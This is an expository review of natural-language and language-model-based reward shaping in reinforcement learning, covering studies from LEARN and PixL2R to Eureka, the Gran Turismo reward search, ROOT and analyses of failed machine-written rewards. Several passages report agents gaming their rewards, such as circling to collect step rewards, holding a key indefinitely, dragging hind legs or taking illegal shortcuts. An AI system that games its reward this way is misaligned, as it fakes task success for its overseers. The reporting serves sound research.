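The StarCraft narration system grew out of earlier work on *Montezuma's Revenge*. To reach the first reward, a key, the agent has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross the room, get past a skull and climb another ladder. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained a standard agent on more than 200 million frames of the game, and it still scored 0.

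They then trained an agent using a list of English commands, such as "Get the key", and a neural network that detected when the agent had earned the bonus for each one. The StarCraft team later adopted this scheme. To make the network's training pairs, the researchers played through the game several times themselves and saved 15,000 frames. Code that searched the screen for known objects then identified which of 18 commands the frames satisfied. As in StarCraft II, someone had to write a detector for the commands before the network could learn them.

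After 10 million frames the agent scored 500 points, while the best of seven methods without language scored 76. The agent's score rose to 3,500 after 60 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the other agents had no instructions. An agent that used no language but received an automatic bonus for unfamiliar situations had explored as many rooms after 10 million frames.

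There is better evidence that the commands helped the agent reuse what it had learned. The network still recognised commands in a room that the researchers had left out of its training data. The agent took a long time to climb down its first ladder but often managed later ones on the first try.

### Three-second clips and strangers' sentences

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) collected the sentences for *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* from workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers cut 20 recordings of people playing *Montezuma's Revenge* into 2,708 three-second clips. The workers watched the clips and wrote what they would tell a friend to make the friend play that way.

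Three workers described each clip. The researchers threw out sets of answers that contained generic remarks such as "Good game!" or that were nearly identical, leaving 6,870 descriptions. They didn't correct the rest, so the data include errors such as "ladder dwon and running this away".

Their system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), is a classifier that estimates whether a sentence matches what the agent has been doing. Its only information about the agent's behaviour is the share of steps spent on each of the game's 18 actions. The researchers created matching examples by pairing part of a clip with its own description, and mismatched ones by substituting another clip's description or random shares.

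The potential is the classifier's probability of a match, p, minus its probability of a mismatch, or 2p − 1. The shaping reward is the usual discounted difference between successive potentials. Suppose the sentence is "climb down the ladder" and the agent has pressed down on 4 of its first 10 steps. Pressing down again raises the share of down presses from 40% to 45%. If that raises p from 0.60 to 0.65, the potential rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and with γ = 0.99 the agent gets 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.097. Pressing jump instead would lower the share to 36% and probably bring a negative reward.

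Because the reward is potential-based, mistakes by the classifier can slow the agent down but can't change which policy is best.

In each of 15 tasks, the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Workers wrote three descriptions of each task. Agents trained for 500,000 steps, either with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or with that reward plus the language-based one from LEARN. They reached the goal 903 times on average without language and 1,529 times with it. (The paper reports a 60% improvement, but the increase from 903 to 1,529 is 69%.) Language significantly sped up learning on 11 of the 15 tasks and slowed it down on one. The researchers did not compare LEARN with a hand-written dense reward, so the experiment shows that crowd workers' sentences improve on the goal reward alone, but not that they can replace a specialist's shaping.

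### What people leave out

One task shows how much the wording matters. The agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. The table shows, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the classifier's score followed the share of left and down presses during training.

| Worker's description | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|
| "go to the left and go under skulls and then down the ladder" | 0.33 | 0.16 |
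| "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| "move to the left and go under the skulls" | 0.27 | −0.63 |

The third worker's description left out the ladder, so the classifier's score tended to fall when the agent pressed down, which it had to do to finish. The first two descriptions significantly sped up learning, but the third made no clear difference. A friend watching the screen would have inferred the missing step from seeing the ladder.

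The task on which language slowed learning had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". The game has separate actions for jumping straight up, left and right, but people tend to say "jump" for all three. The classifier never learned a reliable link between the word and the actions.

Goyal and colleagues also added random noise to the potential on one task, and language still helped even when the noise was large. This suggests that the method can tolerate random errors, but the confusion over "jump" was a consistent error, which doesn't average out.

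Action shares also lose the order of events, so "jump, then go left" looks the same as "go left, then jump". *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses the whole sequence of actions and a language model that accounts for context, and reports better results.

### From action counts to camera images

LEARN also cannot tell whether the agent is near a ladder when it presses down. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) therefore compared sentences with images from three cameras. The agent was a simulated robot arm with 13 tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a window. Mechanical Turk workers watched videos of the arm and wrote 520 descriptions, using only 264 different words.

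The network learned to give a score that grows as the arm makes progress. For a matching video and description, the target rises from about 0 at the start to 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. For a mismatch, it falls to −1. When a scene contained several objects, the researchers made mismatches from descriptions of the other objects, because otherwise the network could have done well just by checking that the named object was present. They then used the score as the potential.

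Goyal and colleagues tested the method in 16 scenes that agents could learn with a hand-written dense reward but not easily with a reward for success alone. Language significantly improved learning with either reward. Adding it to the dense reward raised the average number of successes from 79 to 127. The researchers suggest that the dense rewards were poorly tuned and so left room for improvement.

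Ignoring the order of the words did no harm, because "faucet" and "on" identify a task in any order. Word order did matter in *Breakout*, where Kaplan and colleagues had used sentences such as "The ball is to the right of the paddle", which means the opposite if the two nouns swap places. A network that ignored word order did barely better than one that ignored the picture.

The robot experiment still relied heavily on specialists. To make the videos, the researchers trained an agent in each of 1,300 scenes with the hand-written dense reward that language was meant to replace. They point out that people could have demonstrated the tasks instead. The tests also used the same 13 tasks as the training data, with new layouts and new sentences. Workers could describe a task such as "open the window" in their own words, but the researchers chose the tasks.

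### Players who explain their own moves

In *Frogger*, the player crosses a road and a river while avoiding cars and water. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) proposes a way to turn players' explanations of their own moves into advice for new levels. The advice affects which actions the agent tries but doesn't change the reward.

A player might move up and say, "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me." A neural network trained on many such examples learns to reconstruct the move and the nine squares around the player from the words. On a new level, the software finds the stored sentence that best fits the agent's surroundings and uses it to give each move a probability. It multiplies each probability by the one based on the agent's own Q-values, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

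Suppose there are two moves, up and left, and the advice assigns a probability of 0.8 to going up. If the agent has no preference, it goes up 80% of the time. If experience has taught it to go up only 20% of the time, the two probabilities cancel out and it goes up half the time. The weight of the advice also falls during training, so bad advice loses its influence.

In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues collected explanations of this kind from 12 people on three continents, who thought aloud while playing. The players uploaded their recordings to a transcription service and matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers then wrote a grammar that could generate many similar sentences.

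The advice experiments also used a grammar based on people's remarks, and 1,000 trained agents supplied the moves, so no person taught the agent directly. To imitate unreliable teachers, the software described the move with a randomly chosen rule 20% or 40% of the time. (Harrison and colleagues' shorter account (2018) gives error rates of 60% and 80%, apparently by mistake.)

On all three new levels, agents with this advice learned faster than a Q-learning agent. They also learned faster than an agent given the same example moves without the sentences, a comparison the StarCraft study lacked. However, the sentences may not explain all of the improvement, because the network that processed them could also generalise to unfamiliar surroundings. A fairer test would have given the agent without sentences a similar network trained only on moves.

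### What a remark carries that a number does not

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people say whatever they liked. They recruited 208 people on Mechanical Turk and paired them. In each of ten rounds, one person had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other person, who could see what each shape was worth, then sent chat messages.

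The messages took three main forms. Praise or criticism, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%. Instructions about what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in 6%. Teachers usually began with descriptions and moved on to praise as the learner improved.

To learn from a message, the software estimates how positive it is and works out which kinds of object it refers to. Praise refers to whatever the robot just collected, an instruction refers to the objects in the place named, and a description refers to every object that fits it. The software treats the sentiment as a noisy measurement of the average value of those objects. If all estimates start at 0, the first message changes the estimate for object type i to

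25fᵢz / (25S + ½),

where z is the sentiment, fᵢ is the share of the message's attention that goes to type i, and S is the sum of the squared shares. The 25 reflects how uncertain the software is about each value, and the ½ reflects how noisy it takes messages to be.

Suppose the robot has collected two blue squares and a pink circle, and the teacher's feedback has a sentiment of 12. A plain score of 12, or "good job", can refer only to those three objects. If the teacher says "the blue ones were good" and the software treats this as a description, the praise applies equally to blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles.

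| Type of object | Estimate after a score of 12 | Estimate after "the blue ones were good" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| Pink circle | 6.9 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 11.3 |
| Blue triangle | 0 | 11.3 |

The remark gives no credit to the pink circle, which the score had rewarded because the robot collected it along with valuable objects. It also assigns value to blue circles and triangles, which the robot has never touched. With scores alone, the robot would have to collect those objects to learn anything about them.

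The same step can go wrong. "Were" suggests that the teacher may have meant only the blue squares the robot collected. If blue circles were worth −5, the robot would now seek them out. In this game colour determined whether an object was good or bad, so generalising to all blue objects was safe. But shape determined how good an object was, and the robot could not learn that from the remark.

Sumers and colleagues then had 148 new participants each teach one of three artificial learners. The *literal* learner used the method above. The *pragmatic* learner added two assumptions about conversation to that method: that mentioning something without an opinion ("pink circles") is a recommendation, and that anything the teacher doesn't mention is probably less useful. The third learner was a neural network trained on the earlier messages.

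| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner did well to come so close to the human learners, who had also seen their scores, unlike the software. In a separate test with stored messages, it reached 58% of the highest score using only descriptions, 50% using only praise and criticism, and 32% using only instructions. This supports the idea that descriptions convey more information than a number can.

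Unlike the crowd workers who described clips, these participants taught a live learner in their own words. They could do so because the researchers had kept the world small, labelled 685 earlier remarks by hand, and listed the synonyms for each colour and shape. Talking about anything other than colours, shapes and corners would have required a new list. The neural network needed no list, but it misread negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad" because its training data contained few of them.

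### Matches that pay for nothing

A system that rewards an agent for matching an instruction can miss a real match or reward a false one. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examines models that score how well an agent's behaviour fits an instruction in *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other games. The models gave high scores even to pairs of behaviour and instruction that the researchers had altered so that they no longer matched. In simulations, false matches harmed learning more than missed ones.

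A likely reason is that a missed match leaves the agent with the sparse reward it already had, while a false match can lead it to stop exploring. With a list of commands, a false match also moves the agent on to the next command before it has finished the current one. Potential-based rewards limit the harm from false matches.

Another remedy is to require more confidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model used to judge whether a robot had succeeded output "yes" too often. The researchers then accepted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes in a sample of 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, but the simulations suggest this is usually less harmful than rewarding failures.

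Words that match nothing in the game do less harm. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) converts a short story into facts such as "you drink coffee" and rewards an agent in a text game for making one of them true. If the game has no coffee, the agent can't earn that reward, but it can still earn rewards for the shower and breakfast in the story.

Ambiguous sentences are harder to handle. Yun (2020), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Natural Language Reward Shaping Models to Spatial Relations*, suspected that PixL2R only recognised objects and ignored how they were arranged. Yun therefore put two objects of the target's kind, such as two buttons, in each scene and asked Mechanical Turk workers to make clear which one they meant. Many didn't, and Yun removed their descriptions by hand. Most of the remaining descriptions were simple, such as "push the left button".

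PixL2R showed no weakness in the test. Agents that used it succeeded about as often as agents with the hand-written dense reward, and far more often than agents rewarded only for success. But a version trained on the original data without any description containing "left" or "right" did at least as well as the others, so the test probably didn't require the network to understand those words.

Yun suspects that the scenes were too easy. Before a video could be made, an agent had to learn the scene from the hand-written reward, and Yun replaced any scene in which it failed. This may have removed crowded scenes, where a precise description would matter most. The agents also received a reward for pressing the correct button, so they may have needed language only to reach the buttons, and could then have found the right one by trial and error.

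Yun proposes having a second worker read each description and point to the object it refers to, and keeping the description only if that worker chooses correctly. This would let lay people catch ambiguous sentences, so a specialist wouldn't have to read them all.

### Tests with lay people since 2025

Some recent studies give lay participants the text instead of letting them write it. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants watched videos of agents and rated how well the agents followed a written specification supplied by the researchers. This tests whether people recognise the behaviour a text describes, but not whether they can write the text, which is harder.

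*QuickLAP* (2025) gives participants a more active role. Non-experts corrected a simulated car's driving with a steering wheel and language, then rated how understandable, predictable and easy to use the system was. The study used a car because controlling a robot arm takes much longer to learn, and people struggling with the controls would have made the results harder to interpret.

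## Language models that write reward code: Eureka and Gran Turismo

In the StarCraft II narration system, the agent could earn a bonus for "build a supply depot" only because a programmer had written a rule for detecting new depots. A language model that can program could write such rules, along with the rest of the reward function. Eureka, which Nvidia introduced in 2023, is the best-known attempt at this.

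### The Eureka loop

Eureka starts with a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, which shows what variables a reward function can use. A language model (originally GPT-4) uses these to write a batch of reward functions in Python, and Eureka trains a separate agent on each. It then scores the agents with a *fitness function*, a task metric written as code. The model then receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of the values of each reward component during training. The model writes variations on that function, and the cycle repeats.

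Recording each reward component separately helps the model find faults that a single score would not show. Suppose a walking robot earns one reward for staying upright and another for speed. If the upright reward soon reaches its maximum while the speed reward stays near zero, the robot has learned to stand still, and the model can give speed more weight.

The loop automates the trial and error that specialists do by hand, so its rewards may also overfit to the algorithm that trains the agents. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that Eureka outperformed human experts on most of its tasks. Eureka had the advantage of many attempts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes its search as covering hundreds of candidates.

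Eureka needed the environment's source code, a metric and a fast simulator. The code had to be available and readable, but commercial software often doesn't provide that, and a robot that learns in the real world has no environment code to read. The simulator had to run many copies of the task at once because Eureka trained a separate agent for each candidate reward function.

The metric could be as hard to write as a reward. In a later release of Eureka, the metric for a four-legged robot called Ant uses an internal variable that is not among the robot's observations. Cardenoso and Caarls wanted to measure forward speed instead, which required calling other internal parts of the simulator. Someone who knew only what good running looks like could not have made that change.

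Text2Reward, published in 2024, replaces the metric with a person who watches the trained agent and describes what should change. But commenting on every agent in a search as broad as Eureka's would be a lot of work.

### A racing driver from one sentence

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to search broadly without a metric while asking a person to comment on only one agent per round. They tested this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where Sony's agent GT Sophy had already outraced top human players. GT Sophy was a demanding benchmark because reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined its reward over time.

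The user types a goal. In the main experiment, it was "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The researchers chose vague wording so that their own ideas about a good reward would not influence the result.

The language model also received a list of the variables that describe the cars and the track, with their names, types and comments. It did not see the code that determines how cars move, so it had to rely on what it had learned about physics and racing. The researchers acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting the variables properly. They also told the model that a car is off the track if any of its four tyres leaves the racing area. Specialists had to prepare all of this information, although a player could have typed the goal.

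Each search had four rounds, and each round had five steps:

1. GPT-4o describes the components of a reward in English, then writes them as code and gives each a weight. It does this ten times. The software runs each reward function on random game states and returns any error messages to the model until the code works.
2. A filter keeps the five most promising reward functions.
3. The software trains one agent on each of the five.
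4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, and the Bradley–Terry model turns its ten choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and writes comments, which go into the next round's prompt with that agent's reward code and training record.

The filter uses a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check each reward function against GPT-4.1's choices from earlier rounds. It has no earlier choices to use in the first round and only 30 by the last. Ma and colleagues later found that the filter needs about 100 choices to do comfortably better than guessing, so it probably helped little.

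The comparisons in step 4 were more reliable. Ten people familiar with the game judged some of the same pairs using only video, and any two of them agreed 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time when it had video and numerical data about the drive, but only 63.0% with video alone.

Each search took a lot of computing time. Training GT Sophy normally takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The researchers trained each candidate for a fifth as long, or about two days at the same rate. A search trains 20 candidates, so it would take about 40 days on that equipment, and training the final agent in full would take another ten.

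### Ten valid agents out of ten

The researchers tested each final agent in four-lap races, starting it in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. A fast agent might still ram other cars or cut corners, and some did take illegal shortcuts, so an agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time in contact with other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. This rule favours GT Sophy because it passes by definition.

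The researchers ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. The first was the full version, and the second wrote and trained only one reward per round, as Text2Reward does, with a person still commenting. In the third, a language model wrote the comments instead of a person.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
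|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres behind the leader, compared with 549 metres for a human expert who has over 25 years of experience in the series and regularly ranks in the top 5% of players.

Human comments made the clearest difference. If they had no effect, a gap as large as 10 to 3 would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The evidence that training more candidates helps is weaker, since a gap of 3 to 1 could easily be luck. The best agent in each of the three versions was picked from ten, so it shows what the system can achieve, not what a user should expect from a single search.

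One of the researchers wrote all the comments. This person knew the game, its variables and reinforcement learning, and could write comments that the language model could easily turn into code. The result shows that a specialist can replace much of the work of designing a reward with a few comments. The study did not test how well a racing fan's comments would work.

The researchers also asked for racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in the game. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each. The experiments used only one car and one track.

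### The right ingredients in the wrong amounts

The machine-written rewards resembled GT Sophy's. Ma and colleagues sorted the components of 200 of them into categories.

| Component | In GT Sophy's reward? | Share of machine-written rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress around the track | Yes | 100% |
| Staying within the track's limits | Yes | 100% |
| Avoiding collisions | Yes | 100% |
| Driving smoothly | Yes | 91% |
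| Gaining places | Yes | 58.5% |
| Staying near the centre of the track | No | 55% |
| Crossing the finish line | No | 15.5% |

GT Sophy's designers went into more detail about collisions. Their reward has a penalty for any contact and a second penalty for contact that appears to be GT Sophy's fault. The second penalty grows with the square of the difference in the cars' velocities.

Over half of the machine-written rewards favoured the centre of the track, as several hand-written driving rewards do. A reward's similarity to GT Sophy's reward correlated only weakly (−0.18) with the finishing position of the agent trained on it.

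The weights seem to have caused more trouble than the choice of components. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of the machine-written rewards closely match the one that had produced the best agent. They then retrained agents on two poor rewards adjusted this way. One agent improved, while the other finished higher but had more collisions. Training on a reward that correlates almost perfectly with a good one can therefore still produce different behavior.

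The language model had to set these weights when it wrote the code, before any agent had trained with them. The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study had the same difficulty, because they had to judge in advance how their numbers would add up over a run.

### LEARN-Opt and the missing metric

Cardenoso and Caarls designed LEARN-Opt to work without either the human comments or the metric. (It is unrelated to LEARN, the 2019 classifier for crowd workers' sentences.) A user supplies an objective, such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", and a description of the robot in words. The language model then writes candidate rewards and the code that evaluates the resulting agents.

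To judge them, the system creates three *analysers*. For each one, the model reasons about what good performance means, proposes a measurement, and writes code to calculate it and rank the agents. Each analyser picks a winner, and the majority decides which reward the model will revise in the next round. The vote is meant to prevent one analyser's poor measurement from deciding the result.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model. For comparison, they trained agents on the simulator's default rewards. The table shows how the rewards performed when they trained new agents from different random starting points.

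| Task and measurement | Default reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| Hover: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
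| Open a cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On average, both systems did worse than the default reward on every task. Each system's best run out of ten beat the default on four of the five tasks, though often by less than the variation between training runs. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result.

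This advice makes a metric necessary again. The researchers identified the best of the ten rewards with measurements they had written themselves, such as average forward speed. A user without such a measurement would have to judge ten trained agents by eye. Ten searches also require ten times as much training as one, about 400 agents in total, because each search tries eight rewards in each of five rounds.

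A human metric also made individual searches more reliable. When the researchers gave LEARN-Opt their own measurements during the search, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost the same as with the default reward. The average distance in the hovering task fell from 0.75 to 0.46.

Writing the description of the robot also takes specialist knowledge. For the pole task, the description lists what each number in the agent's input means, the range of starting positions and the angle at which a run ends. Cardenoso and Caarls put these descriptions together from software documentation and the simulator's source code, so a person had to read the code even though LEARN-Opt never does.

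### ROOT and the robot that dragged its hind legs

A robot's speed does not show whether it moves the way its user wanted. A robot dog asked to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, and still earn plenty of reward for moving forward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such problems in video of the trained agents.

ROOT keeps a branching record of every reward it has tried, with the resulting agent, the training data and a description of the agent's movements written by a video model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model reads this record and proposes which reward to revise and how. The same model then criticises the proposal using a second prompt, and uses a third to turn the discussion into instructions for writing the next reward. If a change makes the results worse, ROOT can go back to an earlier reward and try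 a different change.

RF-Agent (2025) also organises its search as a tree. According to Sadikoglu and colleagues, it chooses which branch to develop partly by numerical task scores, so it still needs a metric. ROOT can use measurements such as speed and survival as evidence, but it selects its final agent by how well the recorded descriptions match the requested behaviour.

The researchers compared ROOT with five other systems on seven tasks. Five of the tasks required a particular way of moving, and for these the researchers wrote separate measures of how accurately the legs followed the requested pattern.

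| Requested movement | ROOT | Eureka | Best of the five other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog: trot | 86.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% (Eureka) |
| Robot dog: pace | 78.4% | 74.9% | 77.5% (Text2Reward) |
| Robot dog: canter | 70.5% | 0.8% | 70.8% (LAPP) |
| Ant: crawl sideways like a crab | 47.7% | 1.8% | 65.2% (Text2Reward) |
| Ant: creep like a spider | 35.5% | 1.0% | 54.4% (LAPP) |

ROOT came first or second on every task, while the other systems were less consistent. For example, LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's choices between runs, had the highest accuracy on two of these movements but scored 0% on the trot.

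ROOT received the most help on the two tasks with the highest scores. The prompt for trotting and pacing required every reward to include components for body height, time with the feet in the air, and the timing of each foot's contact with the ground. So a specialist had already decided that the reward should depend on footfall timing, which defines a gait. The task descriptions also explained which legs had to move together. Users who asked only for "a trot" would have given the system much less guidance.

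The comparison is more uncertain than the table suggests. Sadikoglu and colleagues tested each selected agent three times, but these tests do not show how much the result would change if they repeated the whole search. Repeated searches with Eureka and LEARN-Opt gave very different rewards, so a different system might have won some tasks on another attempt.

Three other AI models watched the final agents and rated how well each matched its description. They gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the next best system 3.56. But they gave LAPP's trotting agent 3.94 despite its 0% accuracy, so their ratings are poor evidence that the legs moved correctly.

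People compared videos of three of the movements without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred ROOT to the other systems in 51% to 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, depending on the movement. They favoured ROOT on both ant tasks despite its lower accuracy, perhaps because footfalls are only part of what makes a movement look like a crab's or a spider's. Sadikoglu and colleagues do not report how many people took part or what they knew about robots.

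Average accuracy on the canter and the two ant movements fell from 51% to 11% when the researchers removed the record of earlier attempts, and to 2% when they also removed the video feedback. Each candidate for these movements trained for 20 or 30 million steps, and each candidate for the trot and pace trained for about 98 million. In the two tasks where the researchers compared training time, ROOT used less than Eureka, but CARD, another of the five systems, used much less than ROOT.

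The trotting agent also worked on a real robot dog without further training. In seven or eight trials per controller, it kept a steadier rhythm than both the manufacturer's controller and an agent trained on a hand-written reward, but the manufacturer's controller synchronized diagonal pairs of legs better. Specialists had prepared the agent for the real world by varying the robot's weight and the ground's friction during simulated training and by modelling the limits and delays of its motors.

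### How machine-written rewards fail

Wang and colleagues examined faults in machine-written rewards on small grid tasks, most of which had sparse rewards. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a reward from a basic description, then looked for common mistakes.

One was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for ordinary steps add up to more than the reward for finishing. In DoorKey, one reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, much like the bicycle agent that circled its starting point in 1998, and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

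The other common mistake was writing code that did not match the environment. For example, the code might treat the number for "turn left" as a direction of travel, or refer to a variable that did not exist. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to help the agent.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair these rewards automatically. After a short training run of 500 attempts, their software compares the agent's average reward with its success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the software warns the language model about possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model then rewrites the code, up to three times.

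In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door, and at the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, holding it forever would be worth 1. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in its short training run. Revised rewards raised this to 67% and then 78%. The final version removed the reward for holding the key and penalized the agent for standing still too long. An agent trained in full on this version succeeded 99% of the time.

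The table shows average success rates over ten runs of five of the tasks.

| Task | No shaping | First machine-written reward | After repairs | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8-by-8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

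The repaired rewards worked very well on the first two tasks, but on the last two the agent would have done better with no shaping. For DoorKey, the researchers trained agents on five rewards written by the language model, with five random starting points for each. The choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation between runs.

The diagnosis mattered less than these results suggest, because the repair prompt also contained a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid. With that list and the training results but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. With only the training results, it dropped to 68.6% and 11.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the list, which a specialist had written before any reward had failed.

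Warnings could also do harm. In two simulated running tasks, the software had no measure of success and recorded a success rate of zero, so any agent that ran well seemed to earn a high reward without succeeding. The software warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that were helping. Replacing the faulty check stopped the false warnings but did not reliably produce faster runners.

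Better models and a more complete prompt reduce the need for the repair loop. In a later test, the researchers gave three models the full meaning of every action and variable, and advice on avoiding flooding and weak shaping.

| Model and task | First reward | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
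| Claude Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The final code no longer used invalid actions or undocumented variables, so these errors had come largely from an incomplete description. Another method wrote two rewards, kept the better one, and revised it twice using only the training results. It did at least as well as the repair loop with Haiku.

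These experiments were cheap. The language model requests for the three-model test cost an estimated $9.49 in total, and the agents could train on ordinary processors. But the tasks were small and had a clear measure of success, which Gran Turismo and the robot gaits lacked.

### Could a lay user spot a bad reward?

None of the four studies let a lay person direct a search. In the Gran Turismo study, a researcher wrote the comments. In LEARN-Opt and ROOT, the researchers wrote the task descriptions, and Wang and colleagues used software to find faults. The outside participants only compared finished agents, and the ten in the Gran Turismo study already knew the game.

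A lay user would probably struggle to find a fault by reading the code. The 0.01 for holding the key looks trivial next to the 0.25 for opening the door, and a reader needs to understand returns and discounting to see the danger. Even practitioners often picked the worse of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty when they saw only the numbers.

The agent's behaviour can make the same fault obvious. Anyone can see that an agent is walking in circles, and a language model could use a comment such as "it keeps circling and never opens the door" to revise the reward code. Watching is less useful early in training, when the agent may be clumsy whether the reward is good or bad. Viewers can also miss a fault that appears only in situations the video doesn't show.

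The Gran Turismo system would be a good place to test this, because its users only need to type a goal and comment on one agent per round. Players who cannot program could do both, and the researchers could compare the number of valid agents with their own ten out of ten.

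## Vision-language models that score what they see

Reward code depends on variables someone has to find and describe. A *vision-language model*, a neural network that handles both images and text, can work from a camera view instead. It judges how well the image fits a sentence such as "Open the microwave door", and software turns that judgment into a reward, so nobody writes reward code for the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses such judgments to build a potential, so the model guides the agent but does not define success.

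### Three ways to get a number

The simplest method uses the **similarity between image and text** as the reward. A model such as CLIP, from 2021, measures this by turning a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers and comparing them. Its training makes the lists similar when the sentence describes the picture. MineCLIP scored Minecraft clips this way in 2022, with mixed results. Müller and Kudenko note that such rewards tend to be very noisy. A likely reason is that a drawer opening by a centimetre may decide the task but barely changes the picture.

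The model can also **compare two camera images**. In RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model chooses which image is closer to the goal. The method then fits a reward model to these choices, as Christiano and colleagues did with human choices, and it worked in several kinds of task. In a 2025 comparison by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, learning from a model's preferences worked better than using similarity scores or asking the model for a number directly, although the rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

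The model can also **estimate progress through a video**. Generative Value Learning (GVL), from 2024, shuffles the video's frames and then asks a model how complete the task looks in each one. If the frames were in order, the model could give steadily rising numbers without looking at what the robot had done. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested GVL with GPT-5 mini on successful videos from unfamiliar scenes. The correlation between estimated progress and the true order of the frames was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect.

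### From image comparisons to a potential

Müller and Kudenko's method first lets the agent explore and saves images from the camera. Every 4,000 steps, the software draws 20 random pairs of saved images and gives each pair to a vision-language model along with the goal. The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then outputs 0 for the first image, 1 for the second or −1 for no difference. A million training steps produce about 5,000 comparisons.

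A smaller neural network learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each image a score r, which the software converts into a potential:

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r).

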